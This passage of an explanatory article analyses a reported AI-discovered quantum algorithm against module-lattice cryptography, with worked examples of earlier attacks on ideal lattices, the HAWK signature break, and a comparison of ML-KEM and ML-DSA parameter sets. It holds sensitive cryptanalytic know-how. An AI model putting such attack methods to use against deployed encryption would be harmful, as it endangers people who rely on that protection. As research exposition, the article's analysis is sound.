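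The running time remains quasi-polynomial if k grows slowly enough with n. If k is about log n, poly(k) is a polynomial in log n, so the whole exponent is still polylog n. If k grows like √n, the exponent contains a fixed power of n and the running time is no longer quasi-polynomial. The title that leaked before publication referred to module lattices "of small rank", which fits this limit.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding polynomials, which is the kind of growth that favours the algorithm least. The three versions of ML-KEM have k = 2, 3 and 4 secret polynomials, for a total of 512, 768 and 1,024 secret coefficients. CIRG points out that n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, stays at 256 at every level, whereas the asymptotic speed-up applies as n grows. The algorithm's asymptotic behaviour would have mattered more if the designers had reached 1,024 coefficients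 with k = 1 and n = 1,024.

Aaronson concludes that the effect on encryption built from Ring-LWE and Module-LWE may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the algorithm's dependence on the rank k. His conclusion is plausible for families of cryptosystems with increasing k. For a single system with k = 2 and n = 256, the unknown constants in the exponent matter just as much, and a better polynomial in k would help an attacker only if those constants did not get worse.

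### The source of the speed-up

CIRG attributes the asymptotic improvement to the algorithm's use of the kind of algebraic structure found in the standards. According to Ryan, for power-of-two cyclotomic rings of extremely large degree, the structured lattice is easier to break than an unstructured lattice of similar size. This compares the best algorithms known for each kind of lattice, and it doesn't prove that unstructured lattices are hard, since someone may also find a faster algorithm for them.

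### Integral lattices

The paper's title also mentions integral lattices, in which the dot product of any two vectors is a whole number. These lattices need not have any algebraic symmetry, and they include those that arise from plain LWE. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, even though a fast quantum algorithm for integral lattices might seem to threaten unstructured cryptography.

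Requiring a lattice to be integral excludes very little by itself, because any lattice whose coordinates are fractions can be scaled up to an integral one. For example, the lattice with basis (1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1) is not integral, but multiplying both vectors by 6 gives the basis (3, 0) and (2, 6). The dot products are now 9, 6 and 40, so the enlarged lattice is integral. Scaling doesn't change the lattice's shape, so dividing the new lattice's shortest vector by 6 gives the shortest vector of the original.

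If an algorithm could solve the approximate short-vector problem on every integral lattice in quasi-polynomial time, with the approximation factors that matter in cryptography and no further conditions, it would also work on unstructured lattices in general and give a quasi-polynomial attack on plain LWE. That would be a far larger result than the one CIRG describes. The two statements are consistent only if the result on integral lattices requires conditions that the lattices in mainstream unstructured systems do not meet, or if it solves a different problem.

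CIRG's summary covers the module lattices and does not give those conditions, but the running time may depend on the lattice's determinant as well as its dimension. The determinant is the volume of the cell formed by the lattice's basis vectors, and it is the same for every basis. It is 1 for the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates and 17 for the three-dimensional toy lattice. Multiplying every vector of the toy lattice by 6 would multiply its determinant by 6³ = 216, so the scaling trick would be of little help to an algorithm that is fast only for integral lattices of small determinant. In the LWE lattices used here, the determinant is typically a power of q that grows rapidly with the number of equations, so such an algorithm could be of no use against plain LWE.

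A result could also be limited to a special family of lattices. For example, someone might rotate the ordinary whole-number grid and publish a basis of long vectors for it. All dot products are still whole numbers, and the solver knows in advance that the shortest vectors have length exactly 1. The solver has no such exact information about a random LWE lattice. These examples show how the title and CIRG's report can both be right, though they do not identify the restriction in Anthropic's theorem. CIRG's report refers to "mainstream" systems, so it does not rule out a better attack on some less common scheme built on special integral lattices.

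## What could earlier attacks on structured lattices do?

Before November 2026, quantum attacks that exploited algebraic structure worked mainly on ideal lattices, which are module lattices of rank 1, where each lattice point is a single polynomial. Even there, the attacks found only moderately short vectors, and the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA involve lattices of higher rank. The attacks grew out of the old number theory problem of finding all the invertible elements of a ring.

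### The 2014 algorithm for units

When n = 4, so that x⁴ = −1, the multiples of the polynomial 2 + x form a principal ideal lattice, meaning a lattice that consists of all the multiples of a single polynomial, called the generator. The generator 2 + x has coefficients (2, 1, 0, 0) and length √5, about 2.2, and no nonzero point of this lattice is shorter.

The lattice also has longer generators. The polynomial u = 1 + x − x³ is a unit, which means that some polynomial in the ring, in this case −1 + x − x³, multiplies it to give 1. Multiplying a generator by a unit can be undone, so the result generates the same lattice:

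```
(2 + x)·u² = (2 + x)(3 + 2x − 2x³) = 8 + 7x + 2x² − 4x³
```

This generator has length √133, about 11.5. An attacker who has only the long generator can recover the short one by dividing by the right unit, but first needs to know the units.

Eisenträger, Hallgren and colleagues (2014), in *A quantum algorithm for computing the unit group*, showed how a quantum computer can find them in time polynomial in n. Earlier quantum algorithms were efficient only if n stayed constant. Like Shor's algorithm, the new one looks for a repeating pattern. The pattern is easier to see in a simpler ring, the numbers a + b√2 where a and b are whole. Plotting each number as a point with coordinates a + b√2 and a − b√2 gives a lattice. If we stretch this lattice horizontally and squeeze it vertically by the same factor, the points land exactly on the original lattice when the factor reaches 3 + 2√2, about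 5.8. This happens because 3 + 2√2 is a unit and multiplying by it stretches and squeezes the lattice in this way. We can therefore find the unit by finding the factor at which the lattice repeats.

In rings of high degree, there are many directions in which to stretch, and each lattice has infinitely many bases. Quantum period-finding needs the same lattice to produce the same output every time, whichever basis describes it. Eisenträger and colleagues therefore represented each lattice by a superposition of its points, with weights that decrease with distance from the origin. This superposition depends on the lattice, not on the choice of basis.

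The 2014 paper left open how to find a generator of a given principal ideal, and it did not show how to find short vectors. Jean-François Biasse and one of its co-authors, Fang Song, later gave a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for finding a generator.

### From a long generator to a short one

In 2016, Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev showed how to get from an arbitrary generator to a fairly short one. *Module Lattice Security (Part II)* (Luo, 2026) divides their attack into three phases. First, a quantum computer finds some generator. The attacker then takes logarithms to turn the search for a unit into a closest-vector problem, and finally solves that problem approximately with a rounding method.

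The example shows the last two phases. The equation x⁴ = −1 has four complex solutions in two mirror-image pairs, so each polynomial takes two absolute values at these solutions. For the long generator they are about 16.3 and 0.25, with natural logarithms 2.79 and −1.37. For u, the logarithms are 0.88 and −0.88. Dividing the generator by u subtracts u's logarithms from the generator's. A short generator has two logarithms that are close together. The long generator's logarithms would become equal after 2.36 divisions by u, but the number of divisions must be whole, so the attacker rounds to 2, divides by u² and gets 2 + x.

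For n = 4, every unit is a power of u, apart from its sign and factors of x. For n = 256, there are 127 independent units, and their logarithms form a lattice in 127 dimensions. Finding the point of such a lattice nearest to a given target is usually hard, but in cyclotomic rings mathematicians can write down units whose logarithms make an unusually good basis, so simple rounding works fairly well. Rounding can still leave an error of roughly √n in the logarithms, which corresponds to a factor of about e^√n in length. The attack therefore guarantees a vector within a factor of about e^√n of the shortest, ignoring powers of log n in the exponent.

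Some cryptosystems used an exceptionally short generator as the private key, and for these the rounding could return the key exactly. Quantum attacks on principal ideals broke schemes including the Soliloquy encryption scheme and a 2010 scheme by Smart and Vercauteren for computing on encrypted data, according to *Short Stickelberger Class Relations and Application to Ideal-SVP* (Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski, 2017).

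Most ideals have no single generator. De Micheli, Micciancio and colleagues (2023), in *Reductions from Module Lattices to Free Module Lattices*, note that in cyclotomic rings the share of ideals that do have one shrinks faster than exponentially as n grows. The 2017 paper handled the other ideals by finding, inside the given ideal, a principal ideal (one with a single generator) that is not much sparser. The 2016 method then finds a short vector in the principal ideal, and that vector also belongs to the original ideal. Under some plausible but unproved assumptions about number theory, this extended the factor of about exp(√n) to all ideal lattices in cyclotomic rings.

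### Why exp(√n) did not break Ring-LWE

For lattices in general, an attacker can get a better approximation by spending more time. According to Cramer and colleagues, the best known methods take time of about exp(n^t) to reach an approximation factor of about exp(n^a), where t + a = 1. The table compares these methods with what was possible for ideal lattices after the 2017 result, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

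| Approximation factor | Time for general lattices | Time for cyclotomic ideal lattices |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed power of n | exp(n) | exp(n) |
| exp(√n) | exp(√n) | polynomial, on a quantum computer |
| exp(n) | polynomial | polynomial |

The improvement is in the middle row, but encryption and signatures depend on the top row. At n = 256, the simplified formula e^√n is e^16, or about 8.9 million, compared with 4,096 for n^1.5. The lattices used to attack ML-KEM contain obvious vectors of length q = 3,329, with q as one coefficient and zeros elsewhere. A guarantee of finding a vector within a factor of millions of the shortest would therefore be useless there, even if the attack worked on those lattices.

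Earlier attacks on ideal lattices, which have rank 1, do not work on Ring-LWE because it leads to a close-vector problem in a lattice of rank 2, as De Micheli and colleagues also describe. The security proof for Ring-LWE shows that a fast solver for Ring-LWE would yield a fast quantum algorithm for short vectors in ideal lattices, but it does not show how to use a fast ideal-lattice algorithm against Ring-LWE. An attack on ideal lattices can therefore remove a reason to trust Ring-LWE without breaking it. Cramer and colleagues wrote that their result did not seem to affect the security of Ring-LWE cryptosystems directly, although it widened the known gap between structured and general lattices.

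In June 2026, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog that ideal lattices had suffered so much damage that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation for security. He contrasted this with a 2012 paper by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev, which described the proof for Ring-LWE as giving "very strong hardness guarantees". The 2017 attack does not contradict the proof's assumption, which concerns approximation factors that are a fixed power of n. But it weakens the case for that assumption, which rested partly on ideal lattices seeming as hard as any others.

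### The barrier at rank 2

The attacks on ideal lattices rely on the fact that units can be multiplied in any order. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the period-finding in the 2014 algorithm also needs operations whose order doesn't matter. At rank 2, a basis typically consists of two vectors of polynomials, and changing from one basis to another means multiplying by a 2 by 2 matrix. For matrices, order does matter:

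```
[1 1] [1 0]   [2 1]        [1 0] [1 1]   [1 1]
[0 1] [1 1] = [1 1]        [1 1] [0 1] = [1 2]
```

So there is no direct counterpart to the rounding of logarithms that recovered 2 + x.

Another approach was to adapt LLL, the 1982 algorithm that finds moderately short vectors in any lattice. LLL repeatedly shortens one basis vector by subtracting a whole-number multiple of another. Given (5, 1) and (13, 4), for example, it subtracts three times the first vector from the second to get (−2, 1). Adding twice this vector to (5, 1) gives (1, 3). The new basis generates the same lattice, but its vectors have lengths of about 2.2 and 3.2 instead of 5.1 and 13.6.

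Ideally, an algorithm for module lattices would do the same with polynomials in place of whole numbers, so that each step handles n coefficients at once. Rounding makes this difficult, because the ideal multiple to subtract is usually a polynomial with fractional coefficients. Rounding each coefficient to a whole number can leave an error of up to 1/2, so with 256 coefficients the error polynomial can have length √256/2 = 8. The remainder may then be longer than the vector the algorithm was subtracting, in which case the procedure no longer makes progress.

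In *An LLL Algorithm for Module Lattices*, Lee, Pellet-Mary and colleagues (2019) got around this by assuming an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that solves a hard problem immediately. They first showed that anyone who can find short vectors in lattices of rank 2 can efficiently find them at higher ranks. They then gave an algorithm for rank 2 whose oracle solves the closest vector problem in another lattice. That lattice depends only on the ring, so an attacker could study it once and reuse the work on every key. But the closest vector problem is hard in general, and the paper doesn't provide an efficient replacement for the oracle.

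The rank-2 algorithm also needed a quantum computer, and its analysis was heuristic. Lee and colleagues removed the quantum part for free modules, the module lattices with a basis of the kind described above. De Micheli and colleagues later removed it for all module lattices by showing that, at rank 2 and above, three standard lattice problems are no harder for arbitrary module lattices than for free ones, apart from some loss in the approximation factor. The missing basis was therefore not the main difficulty, and the algorithm still needed the oracle. By contrast, CIRG gives the November 2026 algorithm a running time of n^(O(log n)) at every fixed rank.

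### Chen's withdrawn claim

In April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) briefly appeared to give a quantum attack that needed no algebraic structure. It claimed to solve LWE in polynomial time on a quantum computer when the errors are small enough relative to the modulus. Combined with Regev's proof, this would have given polynomial-time quantum algorithms for approximate short-vector problems on every lattice. The top row of the table above would have changed from exponential to polynomial, at least for large enough powers of n. Nobody had even a subexponential quantum algorithm for the problems in that row.

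The claimed approximation factor was about N^4.5, where N is the dimension. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Chen's algorithm required the modulus q to be at least N² times the fourth power of the error size. Regev's proof requires errors of size about √N, so q must be at least about N^4. At q = N^4, the errors are a fraction α = √N/N^4 = N^(−3.5) of the modulus, and the approximation factor N/α is N^4.5.

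Kyber, now ML-KEM, was outside the range of the claim. Even for errors of constant size, the claim required a modulus q of at least about N², which is 589,824 for N = 768. Kyber's q is 3,329. Some schemes for computing on encrypted data use a much larger modulus. *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the OpenFHE encryption library, names BGV, BFV and CKKS as schemes whose parameters were closer to the claimed range. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, wrote that the result would be "an extremely big deal" if correct, though it did not quite break the main lattice cryptosystems.

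Chen's algorithm had nine quantum steps. Each run was supposed to produce an exact linear equation in the secret and the errors, and after enough runs, ordinary elimination would find the secret. On 18 April, eight days after the paper's date, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found a mistake in the ninth step. That step assumed that the weights in a quantum state repeated with a certain period, but they did not. Chen added a note saying he did not know how to fix the bug and that the claim no longer held, as The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024) reported.

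Before the mistake became known, Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, advised suspicion of speed claims for quantum algorithms that nobody can yet run. Experts could check Chen's work only by following a long calculation by hand. Nobody can run the November 2026 algorithm at a useful size either, but a computer can check the argument using its Lean proofs.

### Claude's attack on HAWK

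The next notable attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of a NIST competition for additional signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described the attack, which used only ordinary computers and which anyone could test. HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem. Roughly, the public key describes a rotated copy of a simple lattice, like the rotated whole-number grid in the previous section, and the attacker has to undo the rotation.

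Luo lists several earlier results on this problem. Mureau and colleagues found a polynomial-time attack at rank 2 for one family of rings, and Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden extended it to all rings whose defining equation has a real solution. These attacks did not apply to HAWK because it uses power-of-two cyclotomic rings, whose defining equation, x^n = −1 with n even, has no real solution. Chevignard and colleagues also translated HAWK's problem into a search for a generator, as in the principal ideal problem, but in a number system where the order of multiplication matters.

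Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not settled whether such a method was feasible for HAWK. The symmetry speeds up enumeration, a systematic search for short vectors. The table combines Anthropic's figures with those The Hacker News (2026) reported from the company's post on a NIST forum. The figures for the two larger versions of HAWK count gates, the elementary operations of a computer circuit.

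| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size. The exponents in the table fall by 28% to 41%, so the halving seems to describe how the required computation grows with key size better than it describes these particular versions. The attack still takes exponential time, and breaking the two larger versions would still take far too much computation to be practical. HAWK-256 is a small challenge version that the designers provided for testing. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, the attack code breaks it in a few hours.

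The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and two of them came up with the central idea. One dismissed it too early, and the other figured out how to make it work. The researcher in charge, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, mostly gave project management advice. According to Cryptography Engineering, the attack extends well-known tools rather than introducing fundamentally new mathematics.

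The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and restoring its security would have meant doubling the size of its keys. The attack showed that an overlooked symmetry can lower security at sizes people intend to use. Neither the ideal-lattice attacks nor the November algorithm lowers security at such sizes. But the symmetry is specific to HAWK, and Anthropic said the attack does not affect the other NIST signature candidates or lattice cryptography in general.

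### Attacks based on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis

A different kind of classical attack appeared shortly before Anthropic's papers. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly depend on this conjecture. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but OpenAI's algorithm takes subexponential time.

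This algorithm is itself galactic. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even the faster of its two versions tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions, which is more than any computer could store. Szeider also found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still subexponential.

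To use the algorithm against a cryptosystem, an attacker has to rewrite the search for the key as a set of true-or-false conditions. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) does this for several forms of LWE. ChatGPT wrote the document, with "a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. The basic case is Ring-LWE in a power-of-two cyclotomic ring, where every secret coefficient is 0 or 1 and the modulus is a power of two.

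Such a modulus lets the attacker discard the upper bits of every number, because an equation that holds modulo 4,096 also holds modulo 32. If the errors lie between −2 and 2, the equations modulo 32 still determine the secret, except with probability at most 2^(−n). The ring structure keeps the rewritten problem small, because the number of connections between its variables is proportional to n for errors of this size. In plain LWE, the public matrix alone has about n² independent coefficients.

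The resulting running time is 2^(O(n/√log n)), if the theorem about OpenAI's method that the document relies on is correct. This is only slightly subexponential. Ignoring constants in the exponent, n/√(log₂ n) is 16,384 at n = 65,536, while the corresponding (log₂ n)² for Claude's quantum algorithm is 256. CIRG describes recent classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation as separate from Anthropic's result. In September 2026, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave a proven subexponential algorithm for unstructured LWE, but it does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

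ML-KEM does not match Smart's basic case because its secrets take more than two values and its modulus, 3,329, is prime. The document extends the method to other secrets and moduli under further assumptions. It also compares the method with conventional lattice attacks and finds no practical size at which the method would outperform them, because OpenAI's algorithm saves work only on astronomically large inputs.

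## What does the result mean for research on quantum algorithms?

Claude's quantum algorithm, like OpenAI's method for 3-SAT, saves work only on inputs of impractical size, but several specialists consider it theoretically important. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who obtained the result before its release, called it "very significant" and "deeply remarkable" (Constantin, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, 2026). Scott Aaronson called it "a huge development in cryptanalysis". Another researcher who reviewed it early told the US broadcaster NPR that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise" (Inquisitr, *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption*, 2026).

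Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT said the result would not threaten today's encryption. Her colleague Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more".

Kobeissi was struck that someone seemed to have found the result entirely by prompting Claude. That is a reason to expect more such results, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is deep. Aaronson and CIRG give reasons that concern the algorithm itself.

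### A quantum advantage where people expected none

Quantum computers are faster than classical ones at only some problems, and the gain is often modest. Grover's search, for example, takes roughly the square root of the time a classical search needs. Theorists call an advantage superpolynomial when the classical time grows faster than any fixed power of the quantum time. Shor's algorithm has such an advantage over every known classical method for factoring.

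For module lattices of fixed rank, Claude's algorithm would keep its advantage over classical attacks even if its running time were raised to any fixed power. The tenth power of n^(log n), for example, is n^(10 log n), which is still quasi-polynomial and, for large enough n, smaller than the exponential running time of the standard classical attacks. Even the slightly subexponential attacks built on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are too slow to match it. Apart from the simulation of quantum physics, most known quantum advantages of this size are on number theory problems that nobody had chosen for their resistance to quantum computers, whereas cryptographers chose lattice problems because they seemed to resist them.

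The comparison is only with the best classical algorithms known today. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for recommending products to customers that was only polynomially slower than a quantum one. Theorists had thought the quantum algorithm was exponentially faster than any classical algorithm. A much faster classical algorithm could similarly be found for module lattices. Anthropic looked for better classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems and reported none, so the gap remains for now.

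The belief that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers may also not have been well tested. In *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2024) noted that classical attacks on lattice systems had failed for decades, but that there had been much less research on quantum attacks. He pointed out that lattices are periodic structures, and that Shor broke RSA by finding a hidden period. Although Chen's claim had failed, Schneier wrote that there were "certainly more results to be discovered". Some of the surprise at the new algorithm, which arrived two and a half years later, may therefore reflect how few people had looked for one, although Schneier also warned that making any quantum attack work is difficult even in theory.

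### How Aaronson changed his reading

Aaronson wrote his first assessment before he had read the main paper. Assuming the result was correct, he concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were not post-quantum. He had heard that the constants made the algorithm impractical, but added that constants "can be and very often are improved".

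Whether the first conclusion holds depends partly on what "hard" means. Complexity theorists often call a problem hard if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Quasi-polynomial time is slower than polynomial time, so Ring-LWE could still be hard in this sense. Designers of lattice cryptography wanted the best attack to take exponential time, which is a stronger requirement. The versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE that Claude's algorithm solves no longer meet it when the rank stays fixed and n grows.

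After the paper came out, Aaronson added the caveat that the algorithm's complexity is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. In the passage Tsai quotes, he still describes its growth with n as much better than anyone had known or expected, and better than anyone can achieve classically.

The caveat substantially changes his assessment. In his original assessment, large constants were the main obstacle to making the algorithm useful on a quantum computer. The caveat adds an obstacle that better constants alone would not remove. If a designer keeps n fixed and adds polynomials, the computation Claude's algorithm requires still grows at least exponentially with the number of polynomials. The algorithm is no asymptotic improvement for such a family of cryptosystems, so "no longer quantumly hard" was too broad.

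Aaronson also pointed readers to a commentary on X by Chris Peikert, which he called "very helpful". Peikert is a member of CIRG, whose statement distinguishes growth in n from growth in k, as Aaronson's revised reading does.

Aaronson had reacted similarly to Chen's withdrawn claim in 2024. He wrote that a correct result would leave the main lattice cryptosystems in a precarious position, "vulnerable to a mere further polynomial improvement in the approximation factor". Neither result would break the standards, but the reasons differ.

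| | Chen's withdrawn claim | Claude's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Lattices | All lattices | Module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings |
| Running time | Polynomial | Quasi-polynomial for fixed rank |
| Why it would not break ML-KEM | The errors are too large relative to the modulus | The cost is far too high at n = 256 |

Chen's claim would have been the greater theoretical advance. Aaronson wrote that a full quantum break of LWE, which Chen did not claim, would "lay waste" to much of what cryptographers had built on it, if large quantum computers existed. Claude's algorithm does not apply to plain LWE, though it can apparently handle more realistic error sizes.

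### From ideal lattices to modules

The new algorithm also overcomes the barrier at rank 2, where earlier researchers had to assume an oracle. Specialists had known about this gap for years but had been unable to close it.

Claude's algorithm is also more relevant to cryptography than the ideal-lattice attacks, because it solves some versions of Ring-LWE itself, while they found only moderately short vectors. This weakens the argument defenders of structured lattices could make after 2017 that the known quantum attacks concerned a different and easier problem.

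The older algorithms are still better for finding moderately short vectors in ideal lattices, because they run in polynomial time. For theorists, the main achievement is that the new algorithm works beyond rank 1 at all, but how fast its running time grows as the rank increases matters more for the security of schemes with many polynomials.

### Could the technique solve other problems?

Before reading the paper, Aaronson wrote that the algorithm "*must* represent a significant advance in quantum algorithms in general". His inference is reasonable, because a surprising answer to a well-known problem often comes from a new idea that works elsewhere. But a result can be new without containing a new general method. In its July attack on HAWK, for example, Claude extended familiar tools to find something that specialists had overlooked.

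The first commenter under Aaronson's post hoped for progress on the hidden subgroup problem. In this problem, a function repeats in a pattern determined by a hidden set of symmetries, and the solver has to find the set. Shor's algorithm handles the case where the order in which the symmetries are applied doesn't matter. For example, moving 2 steps along a line and then 3 has the same effect as moving 3 and then 2. Order does matter for the symmetries of a square, because a quarter turn followed by a left-right flip leaves the corners in different places from the flip followed by the turn. Nobody had found an efficient quantum algorithm for the symmetries of regular polygons, which form what are called dihedral groups.

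Regev showed in the early 2000s that an efficient quantum algorithm of the usual type for the dihedral hidden subgroup problem could be used to find unusually short vectors in lattices, whether or not they have algebraic structure. If Claude's algorithm solved the dihedral problem in quasi-polynomial time, it should also have led to much faster quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no such improvement for mainstream unstructured systems, so the algorithm probably relies on a narrower method that exploits the lattices' algebraic structure.

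A narrower technique could still be useful for other problems with that structure. For example, the security proof that gave cryptographers confidence in Ring-LWE also shows how to turn an attack on Ring-LWE into one on ideal lattices. How far this applies to Claude's algorithm depends on whether the proof covers the versions that the algorithm solves.

The commenter also wondered whether graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points, might be next. This problem corresponds to a hidden subgroup problem for a more complicated set of symmetries. The result depends on cyclotomic rings, so it gives little reason to expect progress on graph isomorphism. Neither CIRG nor Aaronson has identified another problem that the technique solves, so its wider value is still unproven.

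### Recht's objection

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the excitement was baseless. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) calls the algorithm "a total nothing result" that should not be a big deal even in theoretical cryptography. He argues that useful quantum computers don't exist and may never exist. He says engineers have not used a quantum computer to factor any number larger than 15 without building the answer into the circuit. Even if useful quantum computers were built, he adds, this algorithm would need one larger than the universe.

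The first argument would also apply to Shor's algorithm, which Recht calls "a world-changing breakthrough in the theory of computing" at the start of his post. Shor had no quantum computer either. The lack of hardware is a good reason not to panic, but it doesn't determine whether an algorithm is interesting to theorists.

His point about size is stronger because it doesn't apply to Shor's algorithm, which a quantum computer much smaller than the Earth could run on the keys in use today. But theorists value some algorithms that nobody would choose to run. In 2015, László Babai announced a quasi-polynomial classical algorithm for graph isomorphism. Existing software was already faster on the networks people compare in practice, but complexity theorists still consider the result a landmark because it showed that the problem was much easier in the worst case than anyone had proved before.

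Recht also objects to the term "quasi-polynomial", and repeats a joking rule of thumb from his friend Dimitris Papailiopoulos. If log n grows so slowly that n^(log n) is nearly polynomial, then n itself, which equals 2^(log₂ n), must be nearly constant. This is a fair warning against reading "quasi-polynomial" as "almost efficient", but it doesn't affect the comparison with exponential time, which is what impressed the specialists.

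Recht understates the stakes when he describes the target as "a very particular proposed post-quantum encryption scheme", because ML-KEM and ML-DSA are finished standards. ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare's network, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). A theoretical reason to doubt the security of module lattices therefore concerns a large part of the internet, even if it has no practical effect today.

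Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, takes a more measured view. She doesn't deny that there was a breakthrough, but writes that "a mathematical breakthrough is not necessarily a cryptographic break". Her example is the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even if the answer were yes, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems in practice. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, agrees that there is no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the breakthrough. The two positions are compatible, and both answer Recht better than a claim of imminent danger would.

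Recht also says there was "absolutely no need to embargo these results", and that the delay let rumours spread. Aaronson, whom Recht blames for starting the rumours, had also complained about the delay. Knodel disagrees, arguing that responsible communication sometimes means waiting.

### What experts expect of improvements

CIRG considers it "reasonable to expect that the attack will be improved in the near future", but leaves open whether any improvement will reduce the resources needed to break the standards or other practical systems. Martin reports no current indication that improvements would make the attack practical.

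Anthropic tested whether it could extend the method into a practical threat to widely used systems, and wrote that "it could not", in the announcement reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. This is compatible with CIRG's expectation, because an attack can improve enormously and still be impractical. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the algorithm before estimating how many quantum operations it would need, and the estimate for even the smallest versions of the standards was still far above 2^1000. Halving the exponent would still leave it far above 2^500. Anthropic calls the result "a limited signal" that researchers could find weaknesses in structured lattices in the future.

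Past experience is mixed. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published the first test for prime numbers proven to run in polynomial time without randomness or unproved assumptions. They proved that its running time grew no faster than roughly the twelfth power of the number of digits. Other mathematicians soon reduced this limit to about the sixth power, but software still uses different tests because they are faster.

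In 2013, four researchers found a quasi-polynomial classical algorithm for discrete logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic, a particular type of number system. The algorithm relied on some unproved assumptions. An early analysis concluded that the new methods did not affect one elliptic curve designed so that an attack would take about 2^128 operations. In 2014, Robert Granger, Thorsten Kleinjung and Jens Zumbrägel made the methods far more practical and lowered the estimate for that curve to about 2^59. This is a reason not to treat the first estimate of how many operations an attack needs as final. But that attack ran on ordinary computers and needed far less improvement to become practical than Claude's algorithm does.

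AI could make the past pace of research a poor guide to the future. Aaronson sees "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography", in which decades of mathematical research happen in weeks. Recht accepts that AI will only get better at cryptography, but says this doesn't create a quantum computer. A better algorithm could let an attacker use a smaller quantum computer, but someone would still have to build it.

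## Are ML-KEM and ML-DSA still safe to use?

Nobody has published an attack that breaks either standard at the sizes people use. Claude's quantum algorithm would need far more computation than previously known attacks, which already needed far too much to be practical. CIRG, Ryan and NIST all reached this conclusion within three days of the release. There is less agreement about what users should do in case the algorithm improves.

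### The parameter sets

NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism* (2024) specifies three versions of ML-KEM, and NIST also specified three of ML-DSA. All six use n = 256. The number in each ML-KEM name is n × k, the total number of secret coefficients. The two digits in each ML-DSA name are the numbers of rows and columns in the public grid A. ML-DSA-65 has 6 rows and 5 columns, so its private key has 5 polynomials in the list s₁ and 6 in s₂.

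| Version | Polynomials | Comparable task | Public key | Ciphertext or signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | k = 2 | AES-128 key search | 800 bytes | 768 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | k = 3 | AES-192 key search | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | k = 4 | AES-256 key search | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 4 × 4 grid | SHA-256 collision | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 × 5 grid | AES-192 key search | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
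| ML-DSA-87 | 8 × 7 grid | AES-256 key search | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

The third column shows how NIST measures strength. Breaking ML-KEM-512 should take at least as much computation as trying keys until one works for AES-128, the 128-bit-key version of the usual cipher for conventional encryption. A draft description of Kyber from the IETF (2024), the internet standards body, pairs k = 2, 3 and 4 with the same three AES key sizes. For ML-DSA-44, the comparable task is finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which NIST considers slightly harder than an AES-128 key search.

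### The cost of an attack

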